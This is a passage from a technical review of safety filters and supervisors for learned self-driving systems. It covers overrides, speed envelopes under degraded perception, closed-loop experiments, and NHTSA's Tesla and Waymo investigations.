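These filters are designed to change the planner's command as little as possible, but the smallest sufficient change may be large. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports tests of a barrier-type filter on a real car driven by a person on a track. At times the filter took most of the control away from the driver. Near the edge of the track, it changed the road-wheel angle by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees), and before bends it cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton metres.

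In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a learned planner in San Francisco with a rule-based layer that checks each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and physical feasibility. If a path fails, the layer generates several alternatives, such as keeping a set speed or making an emergency stop, and executes the acceptable one closest to the original. This is an override, though Vitelli and colleagues call it a minimal modification. However similar the two paths are, the car discards the planner's path and follows the layer's. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time over more than 150 miles.

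In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, while cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The planner and the layer depended on the same perception system, so these figures concern planning mistakes. The checks would have missed any obstacle that was absent from the object list.

One practical test of whether the filter is limiting the driving function or replacing it is how much choice the function still has. In the barrier example, the filter passes any command up to 1.4 m/s² of acceleration at 80 metres, so the function is driving within a limit. At 40 metres, the function must brake at 3.7 m/s² or more, and if the car can count on only 5 m/s² of braking, almost no choice is left. The filter's formula has not changed, but it now controls the car and, like the trusted controller in Simplex, needs its own reliable information about obstacles.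 Developers should therefore record how often the filter leaves so little choice, since a car that is often in that state relies on its filter far more than the word "correction" suggests.

### Slowing from 94 to 52 km/h

When the speed limit drops, a car travelling above it is outside its new envelope until it has slowed down. Slowing from 94 to 52 km/h takes about 5.9 seconds and 120 metres at a gentle 2 m/s², or 2.4 seconds and 48 metres at 5 m/s².

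The road the car has already checked offers some protection. Just before the fog, the car had found nothing stationary in the next 100 metres, and it can stop within that distance from 94 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it can still stop on the checked stretch at every moment, even if the supervisor takes a second to react. Gentle braking does not ensure this, because after 2.5 seconds the car has covered 60 metres and is still travelling at 76 km/h. It would then need about 62 metres to stop with its usual margin, but its detection range and the checked stretch both end 40 metres ahead. It would hit a stationary car at that point at about 47 km/h. Neither braking rate fully protects a pedestrian who has stepped onto the checked stretch since the fog began.

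Hard braking moves some of the risk to the traffic behind. Suppose another driver follows one second behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The gap shrinks from 26 metres to about 8 if the automated car slows at 5 m/s², but only to about 22 if it slows at 2 m/s². A supervisor that tracks the distance to the car behind could brake hard when the road behind is clear and less hard when it is not.

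The car can avoid most of this conflict by anticipating the lower limit. When fog thickens gradually, the car can keep to the falling speed limit without braking harder than 2 m/s² as long as the range shrinks by less than about 8 metres per second, as in a drop from 100 to 40 metres over eight seconds. If another vehicle or a weather service reports a fog bank ahead, the car can start slowing 120 metres before the edge and enter at 52 km/h. The car cannot prepare for a lidar failure that comes without warning. The developer can allow for such a failure by basing the normal speed on the range that would remain after it, but then having the better sensor doesn't allow the car to drive any faster.

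Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a similar transition for following distance when a car drives into rain or snow. A gap that was safe before is suddenly too short. The paper recommends checking whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front made an emergency stop, and how long it will take to be safe again. If either value crosses a threshold, the car should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre instead of carrying on.

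The fog example from the RSS calculation shows roughly how long the adjustment takes. Both cars drive at 90 km/h, and the required gap grows from 66 to 79 metres. Slowing by 2 m/s (7 km/h) reduces the requirement by about 12 metres, so the following car is back inside its envelope after roughly one second. It must then stay slower than the car ahead for about six more seconds before it can match its speed again. If the following car instead loses half its braking force, and the required gap grows from 60 to 133 metres, it needs about three seconds of slowing at 2 m/s² to get back inside its envelope.

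### A slow car in fast traffic

The formula for stopping distance does not account for the traffic behind. Suppose a driver at 130 km/h approaches a car travelling at 52 km/h from behind. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², avoiding a collision requires a gap of about 79 metres. At 90 km/h, the same driver needs about 27 metres. In fog, other drivers may also slow down, which brings their speed closer to that of the restricted car. After a lidar failure on a clear night, the restricted car is the only slow one on the road, and the drivers behind cannot see why it has slowed.

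Stopping would be worse, because the driver at 130 km/h needs 185 metres to stop behind a stationary car, so the supervisor has good reason to prefer a reduced speed where perception still supports one. It could also move the car to the slowest lane, switch on the hazard lights and leave the motorway at the next exit. The speed limit should be combined with these measures, because a car driving slowly in the overtaking lane could cause a crash.

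### Repeated switching and recovery

Unstable readings disrupt graded limits less than they disrupt separate driving modes. If the range estimate wavers between 38 and 42 metres, the permitted speed varies only between 50 and 54 km/h. A supervisor with one mode for each sensor state would switch between 94 and 52 km/h every time a lidar with a loose connector dropped out or returned.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studies perception errors caused by an attacker and adds three safeguards that require no change to the perception software. The controller brakes hard only after an obstacle has persisted for a short time, avoids abrupt changes in braking, and lowers the speed when perception becomes unstable. The first safeguard also delays hard braking for real obstacles.

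The supervisor can use different thresholds for lowering the limit and restoring it. It might lower the limit as soon as the range falls to 40 metres, but raise it again only after the range has stayed above 50 metres for 30 seconds. If the wait turns out to be unnecessary, driving at 52 instead of 94 km/h for those 30 seconds adds about 13 seconds to the journey, a small delay compared with the risk of returning to 94 km/h after a single good reading.

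The supervisor should also require positive evidence that perception has recovered, such as the car detecting a road sign at the distance expected from the map, because a restarted lidar can report normal operation while its lens is still dirty. If perception degrades again several times on one journey, the safest rule may be to keep the tighter limit until a technician has inspected the car.

### Restriction can take the network outside its training

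When a supervisor changes the car's behaviour, it can put the car in situations that differ from those in the network's training data, a mismatch called covariate shift. Tests on recorded drives don't reveal this mismatch. According to the survey of end-to-end driving, they evaluate the network in situations that a human driver created, whereas closed-loop tests evaluate it in situations that its own driving creates. With a supervisor in the loop, the supervisor's interventions also help create those situations.

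The effect probably depends on the reason for the limit. Human drivers slow down in fog, so a large set of recordings should contain cars doing 52 km/h in fog. A lidar failure may require the same speed on an empty motorway on a clear night, when few people drive that slowly. The network's training examples of that speed on a motorway may come mainly from traffic jams. The survey also mentions evidence that some networks do well on recorded drives by relying heavily on the car's own motion instead of what the sensors detect. A speed cap changes that input, so the network might respond as if the car were in a traffic jam.

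It seems sensible to train a network with random speed caps and missing sensors, but the developer then has to test the whole driving function again, including its behaviour without any restriction, because changes to the training can have side effects. Vitelli and colleagues artificially shifted the car's recorded position so that their planner would learn to recover from deviations, but the same shifts sometimes made the planner fail to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

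Another approach is to make the filter stricter when the network is outside its competence. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tried this with a simulated model racing car. An autoencoder measured how unfamiliar the lidar scans were, and the filter kept a larger margin for less familiar scans. They ran 60 laps with each filter on tracks with sharper corners than those in training, first with the grip the filter assumed and then with much less.

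| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and slightly faster. But an autoencoder that receives only lidar scans can't detect a slippery track. It lowered confidence in sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and poor grip happened to matter most there. Borquez and Fisac say the method depends on such an overlap between unfamiliar and dangerous places. Advani and colleagues found that the unfamiliarity of a scene barely predicted the VAD planner's failures, so a filter of this kind would often relax just as VAD was about to fail.

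### When no safe envelope remains

Even at very short ranges, the stopping formula permits some speed. With 10 metres of range it permits 13 km/h, which is fine in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. The envelope is empty when the highest speed that perception supports is lower than the lowest speed that is safe in the surrounding traffic. The car must then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must also do so if it can't return to its envelope quickly enough, or if the supervisor detects that its own range estimate is no longer reliable.

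A barrier filter can also run out of permitted commands. Dean and colleagues derive the largest perception error for which a safe command still exists. To keep the software running beyond that point, engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate its safety condition at a penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but that command is no longer guaranteed to be safe. A supervisor should monitor the slack and treat a large value as a reason to stop, because the car may otherwise keep driving while violating the safety condition.

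The manoeuvre may need the failed sensor. To pull over onto the hard shoulder, the car must confirm that the shoulder exists and that nobody is standing on it. If it has lost the cameras on that side, stopping in lane may be the better choice, despite the traffic behind. If it has lost its forward sensors, it can't search for a lay-by. The supervisor therefore needs a list of the sensors each manoeuvre requires, and must exclude any manoeuvre that the fault makes impossible.

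If the car loses all its perception sensors at once, it can still stop within the road it has already checked. At 94 km/h it had checked 100 metres ahead, and it stops in 95, including a one-second delay. During the six seconds this takes, it has to follow the stored shape of the lane using only its wheel sensors and gyroscopes, and it can't react to anyone who moves into its path. This works only if the car was inside its envelope when the sensors failed. A car still slowing gently after an earlier fault may run past the end of the road it has checked, which is another argument for harder braking during the transition.

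Cosner and colleagues build a similar precaution into their filter. It permits only states from which a known backup controller can bring the Segway to a safe state within a fixed time, which was one second in their experiment. For a car, this would mean continuously planning an emergency stop while the sensors work, and storing the plan where the braking system can carry it out without sensor data. After a first failure, the supervisor should also prepare for a second one that would rule out more manoeuvres. For example, a car that has lost its forward lidar could move to the lane beside the hard shoulder while its side cameras still work.

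## What closed-loop experiments show

Only a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, can show whether a tighter envelope prevents a collision, because the supervisor's response changes the car's motion and therefore what the sensors measure next. When a supervisor slows a car in fog, for example, the car reaches the next junction later, meets different traffic and records different camera images. A recorded drive can't include these changes because its images are already fixed.

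The test also has to include the actual driving function. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a network that interprets images, reasons about them and plans a path. In frozen CARLA scenes with an added obstacle, the planned path hit the obstacle in 58% of cases at familiar places and 65% at new ones. In 24 closed-loop reconstructions, the network mostly did not correct itself as the car got closer, even though it kept receiving new images. The car had a front collision in about one in four runs without the obstacle and about four in five with it.

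The paper attributes the problem to a gap between perception and action. The stopping formula assumes that a car brakes once it has detected an obstacle. If the network detects one but drives on, the car can crash even though the supervisor estimated the range correctly and set the right speed limit.

### The comparison that would settle the question

To measure what a tightened envelope contributes, researchers would have to run the same learned driver on the same routes, with the same faults at the same moments, in four versions:

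- no supervisor
- an override
- an envelope that tightens when perception degrades
- a permanently low speed limit

The runs without a supervisor show how many crashes the fault causes. The runs with a permanent speed limit show whether the car needs a health monitor, since almost any car has fewer serious crashes if it always drives slowly.

The experiment should compare the adaptive envelope with two permanent speed limits, one equal to the envelope's limit in fog and the other equal to its average speed. Suppose fog covers a tenth of the route, and the envelope permits 94 km/h in clear air and 52 km/h in fog. The car then averages 87 km/h. A permanent limit of 52 km/h should be just as safe in the fog, but the journey would take 67% longer. At a permanent limit of 87 km/h, the journey would take as long as with the adaptive envelope, but a car that detected a stationary vehicle 40 metres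 ahead, began braking after one second and slowed at 5 m/s² would hit it at about 74 km/h. If the adaptive envelope leads to fewer crashes than the 87 km/h limit, the benefit comes from slowing down at the right moments.

Researchers also have to decide which collisions to count. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception methods on 155 simulated routes, each run three times. It counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and runs with a preventable collision. It excludes side and rear impacts, and collisions where the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the speed in metres per second. This threshold is 4.8 seconds at 94 km/h and 2.8 seconds at 52 km/h. Most collisions on these routes were not preventable by this definition.

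That definition suits a comparison of braking, but a test of envelopes should count every collision. A lower speed gives the car time to brake in some cases where it otherwise couldn't avoid a collision. It may also cause rear impacts, which the definition leaves out.

The number of runs matters too, because results vary between simulated drives. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), five runs of one test case produced four different verdicts, including both safe drives and accidents. Researchers need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of 26%.

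Borquez and Fisac's racing-car test has almost the right design for studying tighter limits under degraded perception, but its hidden fault was a slippery track, and the car's perception still worked. Yun and Azizan's filter tightened its limits when perception became unreliable, but they did not compare it with a permanently cautious filter, which might have worked equally well. Both experiments used small simulated robots.

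A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test that exposed an end-to-end driving model for a full-size car to camera faults, fog or glare while adapting its speed or distance limits. The closest experiments with cars test overrides and corrections.

### Emergency braking for missed obstacles

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) added an independent obstacle detector to Apollo. The detector groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no machine learning, so the team could derive the smallest obstacle it is certain to detect at each distance. If the detector finds an obstacle on a collision course that is missing from Apollo's object list, the safety layer overrides Apollo and applies the emergency brake.

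The design also includes a speed limit based on the same physics as the stopping formula. For the back of a saloon car, which the team takes to be 0.75 metres high, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 metres. Fog that cut the lidar's range below 21 metres would lower the limit.

The 64 km/h figure assumes strong braking (7.5 m/s²) and an almost instant response (a delay of 0.01 seconds). With the more cautious values used earlier (5 m/s², a one-second delay and a 5-metre margin), the same range permits about 31 km/h.

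Bansal and colleagues used the speed limit only to sort their test results and did not enforce it during the runs. In the LGSVL simulator, the car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and from one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. The team ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first, Apollo drove alone with working perception. In the second, the car braked from the start, which served as the best possible response. In the third, the team injected missed detections into the object list that Apollo sends to the safety layer.

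At starting speeds below the limit, the worst outcome at every distance was the same with missed detections as with immediate braking. Some crashes were still unavoidable. At 15 m/s the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it will hit a vehicle that starts 10 metres ahead, whatever the safety layer does. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than with immediate braking.

These results give the envelope some indirect support, because the emergency brake worked best at speeds the limit would have allowed. But the supervisor never had to slow a fast car to those speeds after a fault. The experiment also has no runs that combine missed detections with the absence of a safety layer, so it can't show how many crashes the override prevented.

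The override always ended the journey when it responded to a missed detection. To measure unnecessary braking, Bansal and colleagues placed the obstacle in the next lane and started the car at 1 m/s with no injected fault. The safety layer braked a little more than Apollo alone, with little effect on speed. The test covers only one situation at low speed and does not give a rate of false braking for normal driving.

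They also tested the detector on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes. An automatic check classed 163 of 7,565 relevant obstacles as possible misses. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to an obstacle that the software had split in two, so none were real misses. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but the test did not cover fog or heavy rain.

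In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) developed a milder response in CARLA for TransFuser++, an end-to-end network. The safety layer brakes when the network misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side. Releasing the throttle is a small step towards restricting how the car drives, but the response still depends on a particular obstacle, not on sensor health.

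The design can also send the violated limits back to the planner so it can replan before the safety layer overrides it. TransFuser++ can't accept such limits, so the team tested this part separately with another planner. The whole design has therefore not been demonstrated in any single driving system.

The safety layer relies on the network's lane detection to determine which lane an obstacle is in, and fog can impair both lane and obstacle detection at the same time. The team's risk analysis covers this case. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving, a missed obstacle has the same chance, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. If both errors occur, the chance of unsafe driving is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with the older design and 62.5% with the newer one.

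The tests assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, and took place in clear daylight without other traffic. They can show whether a milder response avoids unnecessary braking, but not how it performs when perception degrades.

### Switching to another driving system

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car with two or three complete driving systems, called channels, each with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planner. An arbiter checks every channel's plan against every channel's picture and calculates how long the car can follow each plan before it needs an emergency manoeuvre.

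In one test, the channel in control places a pedestrian too far from the road, while another channel locates the pedestrian correctly. The arbiter calculates that 1.6 seconds remain and waits in case the first channel corrects itself. At 1.5 seconds it switches to the other channel, and the car continues without an emergency stop. This is an override, although it hands control to a full driving system rather than just a brake.

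Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with several other designs in ten MATLAB tests at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. The table shows the results for two tests in which the affected channels miss a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle. Each percentage is based on 36 runs.

| Design | Collisions, one channel affected | Collisions, two affected | Journeys completed, one affected | Journeys completed, two affected |
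|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no supervisor | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second perception system and emergency brake | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner avoids objects from either perception system | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two extra perception systems and RSS limits | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

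Every design with another perception system prevented all the collisions when one channel was affected, but only those with a third, healthy system did so when two were affected. In these tests, preventing collisions depended on having one correct view of the road, and the type of response made no difference.

When a perception system falsely reported a pedestrian in the car's lane, the emergency-brake design and the RSS design both braked at 8 m/s² and never completed the trip. The design whose planner took both perception systems into account completed every trip, and its peak braking averaged 0.6 m/s². When the false pedestrian appeared at a left turn, the RSS design braked just as hard but completed 89% of its trips. The in-lane result supports Nolte and colleagues' argument that the planner should receive safety information before it chooses a manoeuvre.

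Hanselaar and colleagues describe the RSS design as restricting the car's motion, and conclude that such restrictions are inflexible. But the design's limits do not tighten when a sensor degrades. It intervenes only when a command would break a distance rule, and its prescribed response in these tests was to brake hard. The experiment is not evidence against a supervisor that lowers the speed at the first sign of fog, which might complete more journeys.

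The third channel of the Safety Shell could drive no faster than 50 km/h. When the other two channels wrongly predicted that a merging vehicle would stop, the three-channel version avoided every collision and completed 17 of 18 runs. The remaining run, at the highest target speed, took too long. Using the third channel resembles imposing a low speed limit, but that channel also had correct perception, so the test can't separate the benefits of the two.

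Every channel accurately predicted the movement of detected objects for up to three seconds unless the researchers injected a fault. Real perception systems make many small errors at once, which could cause the channels to disagree far more often. Hanselaar and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk by the experimenter's judgement, and warn against applying their conclusions to driving in general.

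### Correcting the measurement

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the controller in charge but change the measurements it receives. Their simulated car in CARLA used two learned networks to estimate its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. The researchers used about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values to train another network, which takes an estimate and predicts the set of true situations that could have produced it. The software then gives the controller the riskiest situation in that set. If the estimated distance is 30 metres but the true distance could be from 20 to 34, the controller acts as if it were 20.

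This is a correction, although it has some of the same effects as a tighter envelope. Greater uncertainty makes the car behave more cautiously, but the supervisor never sets an explicit speed or distance limit.

Miao and colleagues combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect information from the simulator, the car completed all of them safely. With the learned networks alone, it completed only the nine clear-weather scenarios safely, and it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe.

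The success rate depended heavily on the steering controller. Each controller had 15 bad-weather scenarios, and the corrected car was safe in six with the first, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. Perception and correction worked the same way in all three cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction tested with one controller will protect a car that uses another.

Miao and colleagues found that in each of the 12 remaining failures, the set at times did not contain the true situation. In a separate check on new scenarios, it contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. The steering method may have affected how often the set contained the true situation by taking the car to positions in the lane where the network's errors were larger or less familiar. That would be a closed-loop effect, which a test on recorded images would not detect.

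In the 33 scenarios that the correction made safe, the corrected car took an average of 2.8% longer than a car with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the uncorrected car was already safe, the average increase was about 2.6%. These delays are small, but the correction slowed the car almost as much when perception was adequate as when it was poor.

Some of the benefit may come from that constant extra caution. Miao and colleagues did not compare their method with a controller that always keeps a slightly larger distance, or one with a lower speed limit. They also report only one verdict per scenario, without separating collisions from lane departures, so the 73% can't be read as a reduction in crashes.

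### Fewer crashes, or less driving?

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that takes over from an end-to-end driver when the driver's plan appears unsafe. With three different drivers, it nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on the Fail2Drive benchmark, and the drivers completed more routes successfully. The gains were larger on routes that tested how well the drivers generalise. But when the software found no acceptable manoeuvre, the car stopped, so in some cases it avoided a crash but didn't finish the route.

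Suppose 20 of 100 unsupervised journeys end in a crash and 80 reach their destination. An override might reduce the crashes to two and leave 18 cars stopped on the road. With an envelope, four cars might crash and 96 might arrive a little late. The override has fewer crashes, but another vehicle might hit one of the 18 stopped cars after the simulation ends. Researchers should therefore report where each car stopped and keep the simulation running long enough for other traffic to reach it.

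The choice of scenarios can also hide unnecessary interventions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a learned risk monitor to trigger braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that concentrates on dangerous situations. Braking is often the right response there, so even a monitor that brakes far too readily may do well. Measuring how often it brakes for no reason requires long, uneventful drives.

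None of the main experiments includes all four versions of the proposed comparison.

| Experiment | Fault without supervisor | Override | Tightened envelope | Permanently low limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, *Perception Simplex* | No | Yes | Calculated but not enforced | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, *Synergistic Simplex* | Yes | Yes | No, only throttle release near an obstacle | No |
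| Hanselaar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only fixed distance rules | Only in one backup channel |
| Miao and colleagues | Yes | No, a correction | No | No |

Results from different rows can't be combined to fill the empty columns, because the experiments use different drivers, faults and simulators. Also, an override that stops the car in time doesn't show that slowing down earlier would have been enough.

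### How the test faults differ from real ones

The researchers generally chose faults that their supervisor could detect. *Perception Simplex* altered Apollo's object list but left the safety layer's lidar untouched. In the Safety Shell tests, collisions returned once the fault affected every available view of the road. Miao and colleagues trained their correction on simulated weather and tested it in the same simulator. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a supervisor would handle a fault that it does not detect or has no data on.

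Deleting an object from a list is also much simpler than a real sensor failure. A dirty lens may hide one pedestrian, distort the distance to another and impair lane detection at the same time. Miao and colleagues' method is more realistic because simulated fog changed the image, and the errors arose when the networks processed it. But a network may respond differently to real fog, and their experiment includes no comparison with real images.

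Su, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, propose injecting faults at several levels, including image noise, objects that block the camera, ageing components and computer hardware errors. In their case study, blocking part of the camera's view impaired an object detector that otherwise worked well in daylight and at dawn. They did not connect the detector to a supervisor that could slow the car. Injecting these faults would still be a better test than deleting objects, because one blocked camera could affect both the driving function and the monitor.

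Another weakness is that in most of these experiments the fault lasts for the whole run. In some runs, Hanselaar and colleagues limited false pedestrian detections to a short time around the expected impact. In others, a second channel detected a real obstacle only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before impact. Earlier detection of that obstacle led to fewer collisions, but these runs tested brief errors and late warnings about one object, not a gradual loss of range. None of the experiments tested how a car slows from 94 to 52 km/h as fog thickens, or how it returns to normal speed when the fog clears.

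Most closed-loop tests also leave out traffic behind the car. When a test has one stationary obstacle and an empty road behind, emergency braking can't cause a rear-end collision. Such tests favour overrides over early tightening, because an important reason to tighten an envelope early is to avoid braking hard in front of another driver.

*Perception Simplex* could provide most of the missing comparison with fairly small changes. Researchers could enforce its calculated speed limit, reduce the lidar's range over several seconds, and add a car behind. They could repeat the runs with no safety layer, with emergency braking alone, and with a permanent speed limit. The driving function should also receive the degraded sensor data, because the envelope is supposed to make its behaviour on that data safe.

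## What incidents on public roads show

Road incidents involve real fog, glare and floodwater in traffic, so they lack the artificial faults that weaken most closed-loop tests. But nobody can repeat a journey without the supervisor, and public records mostly cover the journeys that went wrong. The most detailed American records from 2026 concern Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's cars monitor their own cameras and warn the driver, while Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, also restricts its whole fleet remotely.

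### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

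Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system to recognise when the cameras no longer perceive the road well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, by the time it closed its preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

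Tesla's responses also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, though it is not clear whether the nine include them. In each additional crash, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and its monitor depend on the same cameras, so they can share a blind spot.

NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and says this stage is often the last before a recall. The agency had also narrowed its description of the problem. In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 it was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, and no longer included whether the car should have slowed down.

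Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. It might not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds to it. The nine are not a random sample of such crashes, and even if they were, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The analysis also leaves out how many extra false alerts the update causes.

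In April 2025 Tesla announced another improvement, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. When NHTSA closed PE24031, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the change or in which vehicles. Without that information, nobody outside Tesla can compare crashes before and after it.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to decide whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert. An assessment of the system would need these data.

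Suppose recognition takes 1 second, the decision and the alert take another half second, and the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds. At 90 km/h the car covers 75 metres in those 3 seconds, before the driver brakes, and braking at 5 m/s² takes about another 62 metres. If the car braked automatically when it issued the alert, it would stop about 38 metres sooner. In fog that difference may determine whether the car stops in time, because the driver can't see far either.

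NHTSA also asks which control actions, such as braking or steering, FSD takes at or before disengagement. The answer would show whether FSD tightens any limits when its view gets worse or only hands control to the driver. The agency has also requested the speeds at impact and the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those distances in the stopping formula to calculate a safe speed for each condition and compare it with the speeds at impact.

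NHTSA asks Tesla for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from two versions of its degradation detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks for the alarm thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. In another request, the agency asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and the unnecessary braking or slowing that follows them, made the detector miss more real degradation. This request suggests that FSD sometimes slows down when it detects poor visibility, although the letter does not establish how often or by how much.

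In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. A milder alert could make sense if most alerts are false, since people learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. But a driver who is looking away from the screen will probably miss a silent alert. Slowing the car a little would partly avoid this dilemma, because it protects a driver who hasn't noticed the alert.

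On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate evaluation, open since 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is some evidence that unnecessary slowing does less harm than missed degradation, but it is weak evidence about driverless cars because a Tesla driver can press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason.

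Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. It could request more time but still had to send whatever it had by that date. There appears to be no public report of its reply, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep such material confidential. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October, describes NHTSA's investigation as continuing. The Fairfield driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash can't yet be added to the nine.

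### The limits of the Tesla evidence

The driver remains responsible while FSD is on, so each of these crashes involves a person as well as the software. NHTSA suspects that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they had to intervene. The letter lists public statements that could have encouraged this misunderstanding, including a post by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The effect of an alert also depends on the driver's attention, since someone looking at a phone might not have responded even to a timely alert, and an attentive driver might not have needed one.

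The documents mostly cover detection and warning, and contain little about restricting how the car drives. If NHTSA finds a defect, it will have shown that the car failed to recognise poor visibility or to tell the driver. That would not be evidence that a lower speed limit fails to protect people, because a car that doesn't recognise poor visibility never applies the limit.

NHTSA also selected these crashes because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. If the detector worked on thousands of foggy mornings, those drives produced no crash reports. Nine crashes would be about one in 11,000 if there were 100,000 episodes of poor visibility, and about one in 1.1 million if there were ten million. Neither rate would show how often the detector recognised the conditions. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations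 in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

### A Waymo car in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and then continued at reduced speed. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) describes what was evidently the same car being swept into a creek by the flood in San Antonio, Texas.

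The car had detected the flood and lowered its own speed limit, which would have been the right response to fog. But no speed is safe in water too deep to cross, so no safe envelope remained on that road and the car should have stopped. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) likewise describes the defect as software that, on faster roads, may slow the car and then drive it into standing water.

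With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 64 km/h stops in about 50 metres, so the Waymo car could have stopped in time if it detected the water from farther away than that. Waymo's report gives neither the detection distance nor the cause of the error. Perhaps the car detected the water's surface but could not judge its depth. In that case, the PURSS rule, which permits only actions that are safe in every credible situation, would have kept the car from driving in, because the water might have been deep.

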